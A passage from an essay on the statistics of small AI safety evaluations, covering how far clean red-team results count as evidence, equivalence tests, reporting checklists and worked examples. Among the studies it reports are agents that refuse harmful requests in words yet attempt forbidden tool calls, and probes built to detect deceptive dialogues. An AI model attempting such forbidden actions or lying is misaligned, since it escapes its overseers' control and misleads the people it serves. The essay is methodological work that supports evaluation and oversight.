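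An upper limit doesn't tell a developer how much a clean result should change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. Kaur compares two possibilities, such as a harm rate of 1%, which would be too high, and a rate of 0.5%, which would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of seeing it at the higher rate divided by the chance of seeing it at the lower one,

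[(1 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.005)]ⁿ.

The new odds that the model has the higher rate are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. With 40 prompts, the ratio is 0.82, so a developer who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now put the chance of the higher rate at 45%.

Kaur works out how many clean prompts it takes to meet several standards of evidence.

| What a clean result achieves | Harm rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
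|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of this rate against a rate half as high | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Would occur less than 5% of the time at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds of this rate tenfold against a rate half as high | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

How much a null result changes the odds depends on the rate of harm the developer would accept. If the alternative to a 1% rate were no harm at all, a null result on only 230 prompts would change the odds tenfold.

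Kaur uses these numbers to answer critics who consider safety benchmarks almost worthless. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, is large enough to meet all three standards for a harm rate of 1%. A clean result would be strong evidence against that rate, cutting its odds nearly 14-fold.

Kaur also says that for common harms a clean result can outweigh a single observed failure. This is true of the strength of the evidence, but at a 1% harm rate both results favor a lower rate. A model with a 1% rate would average 5.2 failures on AdvBench, and one with half that rate would average 2.6. Seeing only one failure therefore cuts the odds of the higher rate about sevenfold.

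We learn almost nothing about rare harms when AdvBench finds no failures. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would pass without a failure 59% of the time, and one that does so once in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time. A clean result lowers the odds of the one-in-10,000 rate by less than 3%, while one failure almost doubles them. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. If the suspected harm rate were below about 0.0014%, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts could not halve its odds. For such harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

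Comparing two models' harm rates is harder than setting a limit on one model's rate. Kaur simulated how often tests the size of the eight suites would detect a drop in harm rate from 1% in an old model to 0.5% in a new one. The chance of detection, or power, ranged from 15% with 250 prompts to 59% with 2,100, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. These figures reflect the suites' sizes, not their quality. The smallest, XSTest, measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and the largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test, so neither measures how often a model produces harmful output.

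### What counts as a trial

All of Kaur's prompt counts assume approximately independent trials, but benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. A clean result would then roughly halve the odds of a 1% harm rate instead of cutting them 14-fold. Kaur describes this adjustment as approximate, but any positive correlation weakens a clean result as evidence of safety because it makes that result more likely at a given harm rate.

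The mistake is even easier to make with human attackers. If an expert tries 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. But one campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose the expert would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model (90%) as with an unsafe one (10%), so it divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to do the same.

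If the expert would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign would cut the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third. A failed attack is therefore not reassuring just because the attack has a high success rate against unsafe models. Kaur made up these success rates as an illustration. To measure the rate against unsafe models, developers would have to try the same attack on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that they almost never report doing this.

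Whatever the trial, a clean result limits the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test.

### Testing whether a difference is small enough

Researchers who want to show that a difference doesn't matter can use an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the smallest difference they would care about, and then test whether the data rule out differences that large in either direction. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the margin in advance. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. Patients with lower back pain begin to describe themselves as slightly better when their score on a 100-millimetre pain scale improves by 9 millimetres, so researchers can use 9 millimetres as the margin.

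Suppose the team builds a faster version of its probe and would accept a difference in accuracy of less than ten points. On the 40 dialogues, the old and new versions disagree on eight, and each is right on four of those. The observed difference is zero and an ordinary McNemar test gives a *p* of 1, but these results don't prove that the versions are equally good.

The standard error of the difference is √(0.2/40), or 7.1 points. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, whose null hypotheses are that the new version is at least ten points worse and that it is at least ten points better. The observed difference is 10/7.1, or 1.41, standard errors from each limit, so both tests give a *p* of about 0.08. Since neither is below 0.05, the team can't claim equivalence. Checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −10 and 10 points gives the same answer, because the interval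 here runs from −11.6 to 11.6.

At the same disagreement rate, the team would need about 170 dialogues for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence, even if the two versions were equally accurate. With 40 dialogues, the team could not honestly report a reassuring result. It could still report that the data rule out a difference of more than about 12 points, which would be more useful than reporting "no significant difference".

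### A tight bound on introspection

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a null result. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models while they worked on benchmark questions, then asked each model whether its computation had changed. In matched sham trials, Ferrara altered nothing. The models' answers distinguished real changes from shams with an AUROC of about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials.

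In such a large sample, even a negligible effect can be statistically significant, so Ferrara used an equivalence test. He reported the tightest margin that the data supported instead of choosing one, which avoids arguments about whether a researcher picked a convenient margin. At the 5% level, the models' advantage over guessing was less than 0.11 points of AUROC, where a point is 0.01. At a much stricter level, *p* < 0.0001, it was less than 0.15 points. Readers must still decide whether an effect of that size would matter, but this one is too small for any monitor to use.

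Ferrara also checked that his test could detect introspection. He fine-tuned a copy of one model to report this kind of change, and it correctly identified all 100 altered trials and all 100 shams. Using the rule of three, he infers from zero errors in 100 trials that the error rate is below about 3%. Linear probes on the activations of two of the original models detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so the models had information that they did not report. Without these checks, the null result could have come from a test that could not detect introspection or from changes too small to detect in the activations. The checks don't show that the test would detect a weak ability, since the fine-tuned model's ability was almost perfect.

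The tight bound is based on 11,216 pairs, but it applies only to two of the eight models, with changes at a single layer. The test of all eight had only 508 usable pairs, and its results for single models varied widely. For example, Mistral 7B had a *d′* of 0.37 over 74 pairs in that test, but 0.02 over 3,646 pairs in the larger one. *d′* measures discrimination, and a score of 0 means guessing. Ferrara sensibly declined to interpret the smaller samples.

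The result also depends on how he scored unreadable answers. Dropping every pair that contained one gave a pooled *d′* of 0.004, but counting unreadable answers as reports of no change gave −0.122. Neither figure suggests that the models can introspect, but the difference between them is about 32 times the first estimate, and a bound based on sampling error doesn't account for it.

The null result also applies only to yes-or-no answers. One Qwen model gave the same answer in every usable trial, but its stated confidence distinguished altered trials from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.647.

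*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines similar safeguards. It adapts a method that fixes its equivalence margins in advance, and it compares two samples from the same model to see how much difference noise alone produces.

### Nine successes among 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial that tested whether AI models help beginners with skills that someone could misuse to make a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to leading models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four participants with AI access completed them (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

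| Outcome | Difference with AI help (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 points (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 6.3 points (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 3.8 points (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

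The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap of 21.6 points, and chose a sample size that would give 90% power to detect it. The trial rules out a gap of that size, since the interval for the main outcome has an upper end of 6.9 points. The result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of ten points, though the team did not set that margin beforehand.

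The ratio is much less reassuring. The data are compatible with AI help making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. The range is this wide because only nine people completed the three tasks, and a few more successes in either group would have changed the ratio a great deal. Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered. They calculate that with so few successes, it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

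Which scale matters depends on the question. A teacher deciding whether to give students an AI model might not care about a gain of less than seven points. Someone worried about biological weapons probably would, because even a small increase in the success rate could add a dangerous number of successes if many people were trying. The trial is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they did not double the small number who succeed. We also can't infer from it how much newer models would help.

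Results other than the main outcome hint at some benefit. Participants with AI help were ahead at 21 of 22 recorded laboratory steps. A Bayesian analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI help would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. But counting steps makes better use of the data, because someone who fails at the last step provides more information than someone who never starts.

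Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, there was a significant gain of 17 points in cell culture (*p* = 0.025, interval 1.5 to 32 points). This was the only significant result among the six success rates compared in that group. Significant estimates from small samples tend to be too large, so the true gain is probably smaller.

### No gain over 113 datasets

A null result can be far more informative when it comes from many comparisons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders, which break activations into more interpretable directions, lead to better probes. They used 113 datasets, with at least 100 test examples in each and about 220,000 in total.

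"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tested whether having autoencoder probes available improves a researcher's results across 113 datasets. For each dataset, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary methods and scored it on the test set, then repeated this with autoencoder probes among the candidates. Under normal conditions, an autoencoder probe was chosen on 14 datasets, but adding these probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also gave no average gain when training examples were scarce or when one class was much more common than the other. To test the effect of wrong training labels, the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

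This null result is strong because it covers 113 datasets. If the gain in AUROC varied between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error of the average gain would be 0.02/√113, or about 0.002, and the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.005.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that autoencoder probes won on only 2.2% of datasets when both methods read the last token of each text. They suggest the earlier dataset may have been one of these exceptions, but they could not check because they didn't have access to it.

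Another possible explanation is a weak baseline. The autoencoder probes' win rate rose to 19.6% when the team let them use information from every token, as the earlier study had, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the team gave the ordinary probes a better way to use every token too, the autoencoder probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

The study rules out a substantial average benefit from these autoencoders on tasks like these, but not a benefit on particular datasets, from better autoencoders, or for purposes other than probing. Its evidence is also weaker for test data that differ from the training data, such as text translated into another language. For that comparison, the team had only eight datasets with 300 test examples each. With the same assumed standard deviation of 0.02, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.02, nearly four times as large as with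 all 113 datasets.

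## What a paper should report for its small-sample claims to be trusted

Small studies often leave out a number that readers need to judge them. Zhuang and colleagues, for instance, had to assume a disagreement rate. Conferences and government bodies have written several reporting standards, but a paper can fully meet the best-known one and still omit most of what matters in a test with 40 items.

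### What existing standards ask for

NeurIPS rejects papers that omit its checklist, but seldom because of the answers. Authors answer 16 questions with yes, no or not applicable, and a "no" with a good reason is acceptable. In question 7, they state whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. They may answer yes if the experiments behind their main claims have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should also explain how they calculated these and which source of variation is covered, such as the data split or the random starting point. NeurIPS warns against symmetric error bars that include impossible values. The normal interval for 19 right out of 20 has this problem because it extends above 100%.

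Some of the other questions matter just as much for small studies. Authors should describe their splits, explain how they chose their settings, and claim no more generality than their results support. They should also disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed ones, though this doesn't tell readers how many probes a team tried. None of the 16 questions directly covers the number of test items, an interval on the difference between two methods, or the smallest effect that a null result could have missed. A team could retrain a linear probe from five random starting points, test it on the same 40 dialogues each time, and truthfully answer yes to question 7. The error bar would leave out evaluation noise and might have zero width.

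The *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) for ACL, a leading conference on language processing, is older and more specific. It includes the number of examples in each dataset, the balance of labels, the exact number of training and evaluation runs, and the criterion for choosing among settings.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, argue that checklists create extra work and that few people have adopted them. Their software gathers published results into a standard record with no compulsory fields. Their framework, which draws on 52 papers about evaluation practice, includes held-out data, baselines and preregistration (committing to an analysis before seeing the results). But the cards leave most decisions made before or during a test to other systems, such as preregistration sites. In the records, a "split" is a part of a benchmark, such as the algebra questions in a mathematics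 test, not a division into training and test data.

The software also can't recover unpublished information. Reuel and colleagues applied it to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organization had reported a score. When several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

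NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments until March 2026 on draft voluntary guidance for choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting the results, which it describes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A separate NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on similar questions. Authors who state which accuracy they mean have taken a first step towards naming their unit of generalization.

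In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. The UK AI Security Institute describes this as a case for maximum transparency. The principle is good, but a team with 40 dialogues still has to decide how much information is enough.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, gives more specific advice. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a power analysis and a comparison of automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators who adjust their method as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A complete record would expose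 most selection effects. But the guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it excludes tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Many safety studies with a few dozen items fall into one of these excluded groups.

### Nine things to report

A small study could fill most of these gaps in about half a page.

| What to report | The error it exposes |
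|---|---|
| Counts at every level: items, scenarios, prompts, seeds and models | Treating 25 answers to each of eight questions as 200 independent items |
| How the team chose the items, and which ones it dropped | Test items that someone picked because they produced the behaviour |
| Every split and seed, with its score | A result that depends on one lucky split |
| Everything the team tried, including probes, layers, thresholds and judges | The best of ten scores presented as the only one |
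| An interval on the difference between methods | A lead that could easily be chance |
| The minimum detectable effect for any null result | "No difference" from a test that would miss a large one |
| Floor and ceiling scores | A probe that does no better than a word count |
| The result for each item | Changes that cancel out in an average |
| A claim no wider than the units sampled | "Probes detect deception" from one probe and one model |

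### Repeated runs and null results

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether AI agents that refuse a harmful request in words also refrain from carrying it out with their tools. They wrote 42 scenarios, seven in each of six fields such as finance and law, and worded each in two ways. They ran every version three times, which gave 252 results for each combination of model and system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model).

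Cartagena and Teixeira ran each prompt three times, and they acknowledge that their standard errors were too small because those runs are not independent. They repeated their tests using one randomly chosen run of each version, or 84 results per group. Of 18 comparisons between system prompts, 16 had been significant after a correction for multiple testing. Thirteen of those remained significant across 100 random choices of run, and the other three were the smallest effects. Any team with repeated runs can do this check without collecting new data.

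Cartagena and Teixeira also took care with a null result. Software that blocked forbidden tool calls had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted them, and the largest difference for any model was 4.5 percentage points. They report a minimum detectable effect of 10 to 13 points and conclude that they can't rule out a smaller deterrent effect. In their introduction, though, they write that models attempt forbidden calls at the same rate whether or not the software is active, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

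The range of 10 to 13 points also assumes that all 252 results are independent. With their assumed baseline of 30%, the formula for separate samples gives

2.80 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/252),

or about 11 points. With 84 results per group, it gives about 20. On the other hand, the models faced the same scenarios with and without the software, so a paired comparison could have detected a smaller effect. Readers can work this out only because the paper gives the number of scenarios, wordings and runs.

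### Plans and failed predictions

Readers of a finished paper can't see the analyses that its authors abandoned. Barrios and Barrios (2026) made theirs visible in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* by writing down every analysis before running it, usually with explicit predictions. They examined benchmarks that combine a request with a photograph, such as a question about camera settings from someone standing on a railway track. The model has to recognize whether the scene is dangerous. In one benchmark, the dangerous photographs tended to be larger. Checking only whether the longest side exceeded 640 pixels gave the right answer 82.3% of the time, which matched or beat six of seven commercial models.

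Barrios and Barrios list 30 predictions that failed. They expected that rewording the instructions would change the AUROC on this benchmark by at most 0.03, but one model's AUROC ranged from 0.800 to 0.859. They also expected that neither of two Claude models would beat the size rule by more than two points, but Claude Opus 5.5 beat it by 6.1. Their released files include every prediction with its outcome, so readers can work out what share failed. They disclose that they left out two files of human labels, one of which was an exact copy of another file.

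Preregistration makes a result more credible but not more precise. Barrios and Barrios built a corrected test set of only 88 pairs of safe and dangerous scenes, on which the size rule did no better than chance. They warn that the set can't settle differences of up to 4.5 points between commercial models. In a related test, one small model gave warnings more often for dangerous scenes than for safe ones. The gap was 10 points over 150 pairs, with an interval from 2 to 18. On the 88 corrected pairs alone, the gap was 6.8 points, with an interval from −3 to 17. Because the paper gives both figures, readers can see that the clearer result depends partly on the uncorrected pairs.

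A team that is still exploring can't plan every analysis, but it can keep a log like the one the International Network recommends. Even a bare count of the analyses it tried helps, because a reader who knows that the team scored ten similar probes on the 40 test dialogues can allow for an upward bias of up to about eight points in the best score.

### The result for each item

Prastalo and Jablonka showed that classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can classify many items differently. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, studied how often a single probe's classification changes when a model runs under different conditions. Servers process requests in batches and often round numbers to save memory, both of which slightly alter a model's activations. Khatri trained 768 probes under some conditions and tested each under others.

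The probes' accuracy changed by at most 0.47 points on prompts, and up to 2.8% of their classifications changed on text the model was generating. The share of classifications that changed was two to nine times the change in accuracy, because new mistakes and corrected ones cancelled out.

The per-example results also showed why verdicts changed. When the model wrote the same words under both conditions, at most 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% when the words differed. The probes themselves were stable, and most of the changes came from differences in the text they read. Average accuracy could not have shown whether the cause was unstable probes or different text. Khatri recommends that researchers report agreement on each example when they test whether a monitor is robust.

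Small studies can easily publish their results for each test item. The team's file would have 40 rows, one per dialogue, listing the dialogue's number, scenario, human label, probe score and baseline answer. Anyone could then run a paired comparison, group the dialogues by scenario or try another threshold.

The team might have a good reason to keep the dialogues private. The International Network points out that keeping test questions private reduces the risk that models will train on them. A numbered list of scores reveals very little about the dialogues, but readers need to see the dialogues to look for patterns in the mistakes.

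### Floors and ceilings

An accuracy of 85% is hard to interpret without knowing what a much simpler method would achieve. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can produce, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The share of the gap that the probe covers is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg calculated a floor for several published probes, which is the accuracy a classifier can reach from the wording of the text alone. One group of probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a model's activations with 0.94 to 0.98 accuracy. A classifier that saw only short sequences of words or letters from the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98. The model may still represent these attributes, but the probe scores are not evidence that it does. Probes for whether a statement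 is true exceeded their floor by much more. When researchers trained them on comparisons of numbers and tested them on Spanish translations, the probes scored 0.97 and the floor was 0.49.

Suppose a classifier that only counts words gets 28 of the team's 40 dialogues right (70%), and a second group of human readers agrees with the labels on 38 (95%). If we take human agreement as a rough ceiling, the probe's 85% accuracy covers (85 − 70)/(95 − 70), or 60%, of the gap between the word counter and that ceiling. That percentage is very uncertain with so few dialogues. If the probe was right and the word counter wrong on nine dialogues, and the reverse was true on three, the exact test would give a *p* of 0.15, so the team could not be confident that its probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

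### Claims with a stated error rate

Claims about circuits often involve a threshold, for example that three attention heads are enough to carry the answer on more than 90% of prompts. Researchers usually estimate the percentage on a batch of prompts and check whether it is above the threshold. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this method on claims that were false by half a percentage point in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. The method accepted these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. It chose from many candidate sets of heads, so a false claim could be accepted because one set scored above the threshold by chance.

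He and colleagues propose that researchers run trials one at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough to issue what they call a certificate. Their stopping rule accepts a false claim no more often than a chosen error rate, such as 5%, however long the test runs. Ordinary significance tests lose their guarantee if researchers keep adding items until the result is significant. For a claim that a success rate is above a threshold τ, the average number of trials needed is at least

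ln(1/α) / [*p* ln(*p*/τ) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − τ))],

where α is the error rate and *p* is the true success rate.

Suppose the team wants to show, with a 5% error rate, that its probe is right more than 75% of the time. If the true accuracy is 85%, the team will need at least 3.00/0.0298, or about 101, dialogues on average. If it is 80%, the team will need at least about 428. Even at 85%, any valid test limited to 40 dialogues would fail to establish the claim more than half the time.

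He and colleagues certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited in seven language models, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each. They had used a pilot to predict how many trials each claim would need, and 89% of the actual counts fell within the predicted range. One safety claim was that removing a single direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. Certifying this took only 120 to 200 trials in each of five models.

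These demands are manageable because a computer can supply new prompts and score the answers. A team that relies on experts to label each item can't keep adding items for as long as a stopping rule requires. A certificate also covers only the tested model and prompts from the same source as the test prompts, so authors have to limit their claims to these.

### One results paragraph, before and after

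Suppose again that the team's 120 dialogues come from 12 scenarios, and that its draft paper reads as follows.

> Our linear probe detects deception in held-out dialogues with 85% accuracy, compared with 75% for a language model baseline. This shows that linear probes are a reliable way to monitor AI systems for deception.

The numbers are correct, but readers can't tell how strong the evidence is. A better version, with a few more invented details, might read like this.

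> We wrote 12 scenarios in which one language model had a reason to lie, and kept ten dialogues from each after dropping 14 on which our readers disagreed. We trained the probe on six scenarios, used two to choose which of 32 layers to probe, and tested it on the other four. It classified 34 of 40 dialogues correctly (10, 9, 9 and 6 in the four scenarios), and the baseline classified 30 correctly. The two methods disagreed on eight dialogues, and the probe was right on six of them. Its lead was ten points, with a 95% interval from −5 to 24, or from −13 to 33 if we count scenarios instead of dialogues. We can't say which method is better, because a test of this size can reliably detect only a lead of about 20 points or more. We tried one other probe on the same 40 dialogues, and it got 31 right. Our 85% may be a few points too high because we report the better of the two. Over 20 other divisions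 of the scenarios, our probe averaged 82%, with a range from 68% to 95%. A word-counting classifier got 28 of the 40 right, and a second group of readers agreed with our labels on 38. We publish the result for each dialogue. The probe seems to detect lies by this model in scenarios like ours, although word choice may explain much of its success. We have not tested other instructions or models.

The wider interval is a *t* interval computed from the probe's leads in the four scenarios, assuming they were 2, 1, 2 and −1 dialogues. The average lead is then 10 points, with a standard error of 7 points.

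The new paragraph is much longer and makes a weaker claim, but it is more useful to anyone who wants to improve the probe. The draft did not indicate that the probe did worst in the fourth scenario, where the baseline beat it.

### Cost and empty compliance

Most of the nine entries are facts a team already has or can calculate from its existing results. Even collecting more data can be cheap. Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 on all their roughly 17,500 runs.

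NeurIPS accepts expense as a reason for leaving out error bars, as it did in 2022. Expense may excuse a team from measuring training instability, because retraining a large model with ten seeds may be unaffordable. It doesn't excuse leaving out evaluation noise, because anyone can calculate an interval for 34 out of 40 in a few seconds. The main expense is often new scenarios and expert labels, and a team that can't afford them can still narrow its claim.

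Recht regards rules like these as ritual, and authors can fill in a form without understanding it. Cartagena and Teixeira's introduction shows that authors who handle a null result carefully in one place may still overstate it in another. Reporting requirements work better when authors must supply facts instead of answering yes or no. A file with 40 results is useful to readers even if its authors didn't understand the statistics, and readers who know the counts can notice when an error bar covers the wrong source of variation.

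The list of everything tried is harder to trust because readers can't check it for omissions. A preregistered plan with a public date helps, but a dishonest team could register the plan after running the analysis.

### A lighter standard for early work

Strict reporting rules could also discourage early work. The team's second paragraph is less impressive than its draft, and a reviewer might prefer a competing paper with a confident abstract. NeurIPS instructs reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations, but authors may doubt that every reviewer will comply.

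Conferences can judge early work by different criteria. NeurIPS (2026) has a "Concept & Feasibility" category for highly novel ideas that a single paper can't fully validate, and another for negative results. Reviewers expect more originality from concept papers, which is reasonable because they accept less complete evidence.

An exploratory safety paper could follow a shorter version of the standard. Its authors would report their counts, how they found their examples, roughly how many things they tried, and the result for each item. They could skip intervals, power calculations and repeated splits if they claimed only that something can happen or is worth testing, and stated that limit in the abstract. The structured discoveries that Olah and Jermyn want to protect would easily qualify. A paper claiming that one method beats another, that a behaviour is rare or that a monitor is ready for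 use would have to meet the full standard, however new the idea.

Authors who later want to make one of those stronger claims will usually need new data, preferably from new scenarios, because they will have used the old test items to improve their method.
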